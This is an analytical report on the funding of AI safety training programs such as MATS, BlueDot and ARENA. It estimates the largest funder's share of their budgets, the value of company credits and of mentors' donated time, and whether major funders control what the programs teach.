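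The main funder keeps a majority in every case until the unrecorded portion passes 44 percent. Because its share is already 90 percent, the missing money could lower that share much more than raise it.

MATS provides the best test of what the databases miss because it publishes its donors. Its list added donors who gave about 8 percent of the 2024 total, and including them lowered Coefficient Giving's share from 92 to 84 percent. In 2025, most of the money missing from the databases came from Coefficient Giving itself, so including that money raised its share from 97 to 98 percent.

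Coefficient Giving could have supplied less than half of MATS's money since 2021 only if other donors gave about $35 million that nobody has recorded. That is about seven times what Manifund's regranters have given to all their projects. ARENA has only $1.9 million in recorded grants, all from Coefficient Giving, so an unrecorded $1.9 million from other donors would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to half. One or two private funders could have given that much without publishing it.

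## What do AI companies and volunteer mentors contribute?

AI companies have given MATS credits and software worth at least $255,000 since 2024, but MATS lists no cash from them in 2024 or 2025. Mentors' time is probably worth more. Counting that time at $50 an hour would lower Coefficient Giving's share of the cost of one MATS cohort from 98 to 94 percent. At $690 an hour, a rate from a survey of MATS's own mentors, the share would fall to 65 percent.

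### Credits and software

The clearest public record of company support for an independent program is the donor list that MATS publishes.

| Date | Company | Gift | MATS's estimate of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Anthropic | Credits for running its models | $35,000 |
| Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini Academic Program award | $100,000 |
| Nov 2025 | Thinking Machines | Research grants | Not listed |
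| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Pro and Codex access | $120,000 |

These gifts can replace money that MATS would have spent on computing or software, but MATS can't use them to pay stipends or rent. They are also small compared with the cash funding. Adding Google's award to the 2025 total lowers Coefficient Giving's recorded share by about half a percentage point.

The Thinking Machines entry is an acknowledgement that the AI company gave something, with no amount that a reader could add to a budget. The gift would have had to be worth more than about $520,000, over five times Google's award, to bring Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 below 95 percent.

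The other programs covered here don't appear to publish a similar list. A company's logo on a program's website is even less informative than the Thinking Machines entry, since the company might have given cash or credits, or just sent a speaker. A company linked to a program may also have received funding rather than provided it. Conjecture, for example, hosted MATS and ARENA participants in London with grants from Coefficient Giving.

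Fellows use a lot of computing. In *The serious people are in War Mode*, a former fellow writes that MATS budgeted $1,000 a week for computing for each fellow, and that the author and a teammate asked for another $3,000. Before joining, the author had expected to pay for such experiments out of a salary, but now thinks this is largely impossible. At $1,000 a week each, Google's award would cover 100 fellows for one week. OpenAI's gift equals about 8 percent of the computing budget that MATS advertised for its 120 fellows in summer 2026. It may not have reduced that budget, because a chatbot subscription and a coding tool don't replace the computers that run experiments.

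The dollar values are also uncertain. If MATS used the companies' list prices, its estimates are probably higher than what the gifts cost the companies, because list prices include a profit margin. The credits could be worth less than list price to MATS too, if fellows used them for work they wouldn't otherwise have paid for.

MATS Research's 2024 tax return doesn't seem to include the Anthropic credits. Cash gifts and money still owed to the charity account for all the revenue that Siviq lists.

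Companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic, for example, supports fellows for six months while they work full-time with its researchers. This spending does not appear in any grant database.

### Philanthropy linked to the companies

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become a major funder. It made no AI safety grants in 2025 but was expected to give about $250 million in 2026. Its interests include the safety of AI models, biosecurity and cybersecurity. None of its money is known to have reached the training programs covered here.

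The AI Safety Fund, which has a longer record, started in late 2023 with over $10 million and support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. All 11 grants are for research projects, such as detecting deceptive AI agents and testing whether AI can help people make biological weapons. The forum plans to spend the rest on narrow research projects too, so a bootcamp or fellowship has little chance of a grant.

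Some of the money has gone to organizations that training programs helped create, including Apollo Research. Kidd quotes a testimonial from Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, who says the organization "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Apollo's funding, like other grants to MATS alumni, shouldn't be counted as part of MATS's budget.

Donations by company staff are harder to find. MATS accepts gifts from donor-advised funds, so an engineer at an AI company could give without their name or employer appearing on the public list. The gifts from Schwab Charitable and Vanguard Charitable totaled $94,000, and no public information connects them to an AI company.

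The possible effect on MATS's shares is small. The two gifts make up 0.4 percent of the cash MATS Research received in 2024 and 2025, excluding BERI's transfers. Adding the $584,000 from Founders Pledge, which also passes on other people's money, raises the figure to 2.7 percent, the most that company staff could have given through these three channels.

Company staff could have given much more to BlueDot Impact, as part of its unexplained $36 million.

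### How much time do mentors give?

Research fellowships depend on working researchers to mentor fellows. MATS reported that 38 percent of fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort called mentorship the most valuable part of the program. The summer 2025 cohort had 57 mentors for 98 fellows over 10 weeks, according to *Naci Cankaya*, MATS's profile of a former fellow. A year later, MATS planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows.

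The mentors work for companies, nonprofits and governments. MATS's *Summer 2026* names Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the British government's AI Security Institute, and the nonprofits Redwood Research, ARC and LawZero. It doesn't give the number of mentors from each. Anthropic also runs a session at the start of the program in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere propose projects. Fellows then have about a week to try the projects before listing their preferences.

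Other programs ask for similar amounts of time.

| Program | Mentor's time | Length | Mentor's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | At least 1 hour a week per fellow | 10–12 weeks | None listed |
| Pivotal | 2–4 hours a week per fellow | 15 weeks | None listed |
| SPAR | 2–10 hours a week in total | 3 months | None listed |
| BlueDot Impact's project course | About 5 hours per session | 4 sessions | $250 per session |

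MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week for fellows but none for mentors. Mentors in the Pivotal research fellowship also interview candidates, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Mentors*. SPAR's *Mentor* describes the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is part-time and online, as a "volunteer research program". According to *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, SPAR offers mentors help with administration and access to good applicants, and their projects can apply for up to $30,000 for costs such as computing.

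BlueDot clearly pays its mentors. BlueDot Impact's *Mentor* gives the rate as about $50 an hour, so a mentor who completes the course earns $1,000 for about 20 hours of work. BlueDot's cash budget already includes this pay, so adding a separate value for the hours would count them twice. The same would be true at MATS if it paid some mentors without advertising it. Its 2024 tax return doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't break down all program expenses.

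MATS openly offers mentors practical help. It advertises their projects, helps select applicants and handles logistics (Manifund, *MATS Funding*). It also employs research managers, who check on fellows every week and keep mentors informed. This saves mentors time, and grants pay for it, so the cash budget already covers part of the work of supervising a fellow.

"Volunteer" can be misleading for someone who mentors during working hours. If an Anthropic researcher spends Tuesday afternoons with two fellows, Anthropic pays for that time, unless the researcher makes up the work on Saturday and so donates the time personally. Public records don't show which of these happens.

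### What would the time cost?

The value of mentors' time is the number of mentors multiplied by the hours each gives per week, the number of weeks and an hourly rate. The numbers of mentors and weeks are public for summer 2025, but the hours have to come from the winter 2023–24 survey, in which fellows reported that their mentors spent an average of 3 hours a week communicating with them. The summer cohort had 1.72 fellows per mentor, so at 3 hours per fellow, each mentor would have given about 5.16 hours a week.

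57 mentors × 5.16 hours × 10 weeks = about 2,940 hours

BlueDot's $50 an hour is a reasonable low rate. BlueDot pays it to people with published research and mentoring experience, though MATS now pays even its fellows $40 an hour.

The high rate comes from the winter survey. MATS asked mentors how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as research managers' help, and how many productive hours that help had given them. Dividing the grant size by the hours gives an implied value per hour, which averaged $690 among mentors who reported gaining time.

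For a rate between these extremes, suppose an employer spends $500,000 a year on a researcher who works 2,000 hours, or $250 an hour. These figures are hypothetical and don't come from any of the mentors' employers.

The cohort's cash cost is also an estimate. In a later fundraising post, Kidd puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so 98 fellows would cost about $4.0 million. Coefficient Giving supplied 97.9 percent of MATS's recorded money in 2025, and the table uses the same percentage as an estimate of the funder's share of this cohort's cash.

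| Hourly rate | Value of mentors' time | Cash and mentors' time | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | – | $4.0 million | 98% |
| $50 | $147,000 | $4.1 million | 94% |
| $250 | $735,000 | $4.7 million | 83% |
| $690 | $2.0 million | $6.0 million | 65% |

Coefficient Giving remains the largest contributor in every row. Its share would fall to half only if mentors' time were worth about $1,300 an hour.

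The cash figure is probably low because it is based on the cost of adding a fellow, which excludes some costs that MATS pays regardless of cohort size. If the cohort cost $90,000 per fellow (the upper estimate of what donors have paid), Coefficient Giving's share at the $690 rate would be 80 percent instead of 65 percent.

The reported hours could be too high or too low. When a mentor meets three fellows together for an hour, each fellow may report an hour, so the survey can count the same hour three times. Of the MATS mentors listed for summer 2026, one holds a single weekly group meeting, and another offers each fellow an hour alone plus a two-hour group meeting. MATS wrote in its report on the summer 2023 cohort that mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss technical work with fellows. If mentors spent one hour per fellow, Coefficient Giving's share would be 84 percent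 at the highest rate.

On the other hand, the survey covered only time spent communicating, so it may leave out the hours mentors spend choosing fellows and planning projects. It also doesn't include colleagues who help without being mentors. ARC's fellows spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

Many fellows also continue for 6 to 12 months after the main program, with less frequent mentoring. When MATS wrote its report on the winter 2023–24 cohort, it had accepted 36 of the 63 fellows for an extension. If the same proportion of the summer 2025 cohort continued for six months with an hour of mentoring a week, mentor hours would increase by about half. The extension also costs MATS money, which the budget in the table doesn't include.

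Even a modest amount of staff time is worth more than the credits. At $250 an hour, 400 hours of mentoring are worth as much as Google's 2025 award, and company employees would reach 400 hours by providing 14 percent of the cohort's mentoring. Anthropic's researchers are prominent among the mentors, so staff time is probably the companies' largest contribution to MATS.

Mentors' time can matter even more in programs with little cash. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. With one mentor per project working 2 to 10 hours a week, 13 weeks would total 3,380 to 16,900 hours, worth $169,000 to $845,000 even at $50 an hour. AI Safety Camp, another online program that relies on experienced volunteers, needed only $300,000 for the most expensive version of its eleventh edition. Counting mentors' time in such a program could reduce the largest funder's share far more than it does at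 MATS.

### Is an hour of mentoring worth what the mentor earns?

A mentor's pay may overstate what the mentor gives up overall, because mentors also benefit from the work. Fellows help with their research, and "advancing my particular projects" was among the most common benefits that MATS mentors reported. Mentors' employers can also see how a fellow works for several months before deciding whether to offer a job. Consistent with this, MATS had 115 applications from prospective mentors for summer 2025, about twice the number who took part, although it doesn't advertise any pay.

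In the winter survey, 74 percent of mentors said mentoring had taken time from their projects outside MATS, and 95 percent said taking on another fellow would have meant less progress on their own work. If a mentor would otherwise have made an important discovery, even $690 an hour could undervalue their time.

Kidd describes mentors as a "scarce group" with a high barrier to entry. They may be scarce even with the 115 applications, because MATS is selective about its mentors and many applicants may not have met its standard. A program that lost its best mentors couldn't easily replace them by offering market pay.

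For the winter 2023–24 cohort, however, MATS was short of money as well as mentors' time. It couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, and most mentors got fewer than they had asked for. An extra hour from those mentors would have been worth little to MATS without a stipend and housing for another fellow, although losing all the mentors would have ended the program. Multiplying total hours by an hourly rate therefore can't measure both the value of an extra hour and the value of the mentors as a whole.

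The published averages and totals imply that the $690 figure is based on answers from only about 15 mentors. The calculation also attributes all the value of research managers' help to the time it saved, although they helped in other ways, such as telling mentors when a fellow was unhappy.

The same calculation gives $160 an hour for fellows' time. But when MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, the average was $13.50 an hour, and 35 percent said they would have taken part for nothing. The alumni answered in hindsight, and the survey left out people who had turned the program down over pay. Still, the twelvefold gap is a good reason not to treat $690 as the lowest rate mentors would have accepted.

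If unpaid mentoring counts as a contribution, so should the difference between what a fellow's time is worth and what the stipend pays. In winter 2023–24, the MATS stipend was $30 an hour, $130 below the survey's rate. For 63 fellows working 40 hours a week for 10 weeks, the difference comes to about $3.3 million. By this method, the fellows contributed two and a half times as much as their mentors, whose time was worth about $1.3 million at $690 an hour.

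Coefficient Giving may also indirectly fund some of the mentor time that is counted as coming from others. Many mentors work for nonprofits, which may pay their researchers from Coefficient Giving's grants. If half of the summer 2025 hours came from people whose salaries Coefficient Giving covered in full, its share at the $690 rate would be 82 percent, not 65.

A program's annual report would be more useful if it listed mentors' hours and employers next to its cash income, without combining them into one total. Readers could then choose an hourly rate for the mentors' time and see how much the total depends on that rate.

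## Does paying most of a program's budget give a funder control over it?

A funder that pays most of a program's budget can usually make it shrink or close by ending its support. There is much less evidence that the main funders decide what AI safety programs teach. But grant lists don't record private conversations, so private pressure is hard to rule out.

### The argument from money to control

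Critics argue that a program can't be independent of effective altruism if funders linked to the movement pay for most of it and it needs their money to survive. They have mostly made this argument about fellowships for journalists and policy staff.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* raises the question of funder control at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News. Tarbell's largest donor was Coefficient Giving. The newspaper reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics.

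This is weak evidence of control. The newspaper didn't report a comparison with AI reporters whom Tarbell doesn't pay. Its list of topics also includes deepfakes, cheating and data centers' energy use, which anyone covering AI might write about. Some of these are the present-day harms that critics of the Horizon fellowship feared the movement would push aside.

*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports a more specific complaint, which OpenAI made about an NBC story by a Tarbell fellow. The story covered OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticized it. OpenAI objected that one of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure. The institute had given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million and wasn't its largest donor. Readers had reason to want the disclosure regardless of the institute's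 share of Tarbell's budget.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* makes a similar case about Horizon. It reports that fellows sometimes worked on policy affecting effective altruists' goals, and that many in the movement support limits on chip exports to China. But an office that takes on an AI expert will probably assign them AI policy, whoever pays the salary. The case would be stronger if Horizon's fellows gave different advice from other experts in similar jobs.

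### The replies

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the center keeps its funding strictly apart from its fellows' work and never directs coverage. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving said the funder was not involved in coverage decisions. Both have an interest in saying so, but people familiar with the arrangements at three news companies also said that the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* claims the same independence for Tarbell's own publication, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

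General support makes such claims more believable because the program decides how to spend it. All five of BlueDot's recorded grants were for general support, so BlueDot could rewrite a course without departing from the grants' stated purpose. Even a restricted grant can leave a program some freedom because it frees the organization's other money, as Caleb Parikh of the LTFF noted.

Long commitments could also weaken a funder's control. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) suggested that a regranting program would be more independent if Open Philanthropy gave it an endowment it couldn't take back. Dustin Moskovitz, replying to a similar suggestion in the same discussion, said he had once proposed an endowment himself, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for whatever it funded.

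A multi-year grant gives a program some of the same protection. BlueDot's latest award probably lasts until mid-2028, but BlueDot will need to consider renewal well before then. The listed term isn't guaranteed either, since Coefficient Giving cut BlueDot's two-year award from 2024 roughly in half before making a much larger one.

A funder and a program may share an outlook that explains both the grant and what the program teaches. Aaron Gertler of Coefficient Giving describes effective altruism as a community of people who share many of the funder's goals. Some programs' histories fit this explanation. BlueDot's founders had already run several rounds of an AI safety course before they launched the organization, and ML4Good ran its first bootcamps before its first recorded grant from Coefficient Giving.

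A funder can still influence what students learn by choosing which existing programs to support. If it pays for two of ten courses to grow a hundredfold, then without asking anyone to change the lessons, it changes what most students are taught.

### Share of money, power to close and say over content

A funder that provides a large share of a program's money doesn't always have the power to close it. If BlueDot's unexplained $36 million came from new donors, BlueDot could probably survive without Coefficient Giving, even though Coefficient Giving would have supplied almost half of everything BlueDot had raised.

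A donor who gives a small share of a program's budget can sometimes stop the program by leaving. Suppose AI Safety Camp had a $300,000 budget, with $260,000 restricted to stipends and the other $40,000, for the organizers' pay, coming from one donor. That donor would supply 13 percent of the budget, but the camp could not run without them. The camp faced a similar problem in 2023, when it had money for stipends but none for salaries.

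A funder that pays very little can still have a say in a program's content. Anthropic has given MATS only a small amount in credits, but mentors who work at Anthropic may have more influence on what some fellows study than Coefficient Giving does.

A funder can also set a program's budget, choose its fellows and end it, as Open Philanthropy could with its own Technology Policy Fellowship, which had 15 fellows in its first class. Horizon is a separate organization, but Politico reported that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" it. A funder may shape a program more by helping to design it than by making years of later grants.

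### Conditions and board seats

Published grant purposes mostly limit the kind of activity a program can pay for. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Training for Good $575,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, the organization's general costs, and an extension for one fellow. The entry includes nothing about what the fellows should write about.

Restrictions on a grant can still affect how an organization develops. Most of Coefficient Giving's money for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative was for student groups and outreach, so the initiative couldn't freely move it to its research fellowship. The full award documents aren't public and may contain other conditions.

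A seat on the board would give a funder a more direct say. Outside AI training, for example, Cari Tuna sits on the board of GiveWell, whose chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's board. Grant lists don't include board members, but US tax returns and British company filings do, so readers can check each program.

GiveWell also limits its dependence on these funders by capping their support at 20 percent of its operating expenses. Such a cap protects a program only if it can raise enough money elsewhere. Under that rule, Coefficient Giving could have paid only $585,000 of the $2.9 million that MATS Research spent in 2024. Together with the roughly $706,000 from other donors, excluding BERI's transfers, that would have covered less than half of the total.

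### What happened when Good Ventures withdrew?

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work, which together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Good Ventures made the decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and said it was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work.

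A small part of a donor's giving can be most of a recipient's income. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's posts in *lukeprog's quick takes*, put Good Ventures' grants at about $600 million a year. Five percent of that is $30 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has awarded in total to ARENA, ML4Good, PIBBSS, ERA and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

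The withdrawals affected some training programs. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2025) lists SPARC and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teach reasoning skills, and Non-Trivial, which works with high school students. Benjamin Todd, who had just evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), estimated that groups in areas Good Ventures avoided had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funding in that round.

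Non-Trivial had a $1 million funding gap at the time. In 2026, Moskovitz helped fund Non-Trivial Ventures, apparently the same organization, through SFF, although his foundation had stopped funding this kind of work.

When a funder withdraws, a project's survival depends on who else will pay for it. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reports that another funder agreed to support insect welfare work at Rethink Priorities, a research group, through 2026, but that other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

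Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. It became open to grants on whether AI systems can have moral status and to more right-of-center AI policy work, among other areas. The announcement didn't mention high school outreach or rationality training.

These exits don't look like attempts to change what the programs taught. Good Ventures said its leaders had too little time and energy for so many areas, and Moskovitz declined to explain individual decisions because he expected people to fight over each detail. A program that doesn't know what a donor disliked can't easily win the donor back by changing its teaching.

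Other programs might still become more cautious. Habryka thought that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could make a grant less likely, though he accepted that Open Philanthropy itself worked with its critics. Moskovitz acknowledged a chilling effect among Open Philanthropy's staff, based on Habryka's account of how they felt, and said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it.

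A commenter under *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* raises another possible taboo, citing Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore claimed that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they want to keep their influence with AI companies. Muehlhauser later posted examples of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees criticizing those companies, although a few of the people listed were not grantees. The examples show that staff and grantees can criticize AI companies, but that is a smaller step than campaigning for a pause.

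### Did programs change their plans after a refusal?

After funders turned AI Safety Camp down, it changed its staffing but kept its projects on stopping or pausing AI development.

The clearest change of plan was Habryka's decision to stop working on Lightspeed Grants, a grantmaking project. He wrote in the discussion under Berger's post that he stopped largely because Open Philanthropy would fund only his organization's work on the website LessWrong. He had hoped Lightspeed would help donors other than Jaan Tallinn give money, so Open Philanthropy's restriction held back an attempt to make the field less dependent on it. Habryka returned to the idea in 2026 with Lightcone Commons, whose planned donors included Moskovitz.

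Two cases are too few to show how common such changes are. The records also don't include topics that organizers dropped before applying because they expected a refusal.

### Why do programs stay dependent on one funder?

People who make these grants and people who receive them both want more donors. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called the reliance on Good Ventures a structural risk. Todd wrote that organizations often get 80 percent of their money from this one donor, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation".

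Grants that only cover costs may help explain the problem. A commenter under Berger's post wrote that growing businesses often spend 20 to 60 percent of their budgets on sales and marketing, while a nonprofit with a $200,000 project usually gets a $200,000 grant and has to look for new donors in its spare time. The commenter suggested that 20 to 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's money could go toward this kind of growth.

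Small donors can help new groups start, but a large funder often takes over the funding later. Manifund argues that many part-time grantmakers will notice opportunities that one foundation misses. Its best example is Timaeus, a research group that got its first $143,000 from Manifund's regranters in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The early grants let Timaeus start without Coefficient Giving's approval, but they are now a tiny part of its funding.

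### Does Coefficient Giving count as an effective altruist funder?

When Coefficient Giving changed its name, Gertler wrote that its relationship with the effective altruism movement would stay the same and that it would keep funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said the label had "a lot of baggage" but that the goal of using evidence to help others as much as possible was central to Coefficient Giving's work. He added that many of its staff came from outside the movement.

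Open Philanthropy's critics put more weight on the effective altruism label. The Washington Examiner notes that others have called Open Philanthropy a "pillar" of the effective altruism movement and that Moskovitz has publicly identified with it. Both descriptions are compatible with Berger's, because a funder can support the movement and share its methods while spending much of its money on vaccines or housing policy.

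The total depends heavily on the choice of label. The table covers recorded grants to MATS, BlueDot, ARENA, ML4Good, AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS, ERA and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which come to $87.2 million, excluding matching pledges.

| Funders counted as effective altruist | Amount | Share of recorded money |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund and FTX Future Fund | $1.1 million | 1% |
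| Those two and SFF | $3.7 million | 4% |
| Those two and Coefficient Giving | $83.7 million | 96% |
| All four | $86.3 million | 99% |

If donors outside the movement gave BlueDot's unexplained $36 million, the 96 percent would fall to 68 percent.

The 96 percent can reasonably include Coefficient Giving if the question is whether the money comes from people who support effective altruism. But it doesn't measure the movement's control over the programs, because the movement doesn't control Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In 2024, Good Ventures cut funding for areas that Habryka and others in the movement valued highly, and neither they nor Open Philanthropy's staff could stop it.

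Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagree about how much of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the couple. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024. Muehlhauser said this estimate was wrong, including for the AI governance and policy team.

The next large donors may be people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing. Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the main channels for their donations, though Berger said it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". If some of that money pays for training, critics may worry less about effective altruism and more about Anthropic's shareholders funding the people who will study and regulate the company.
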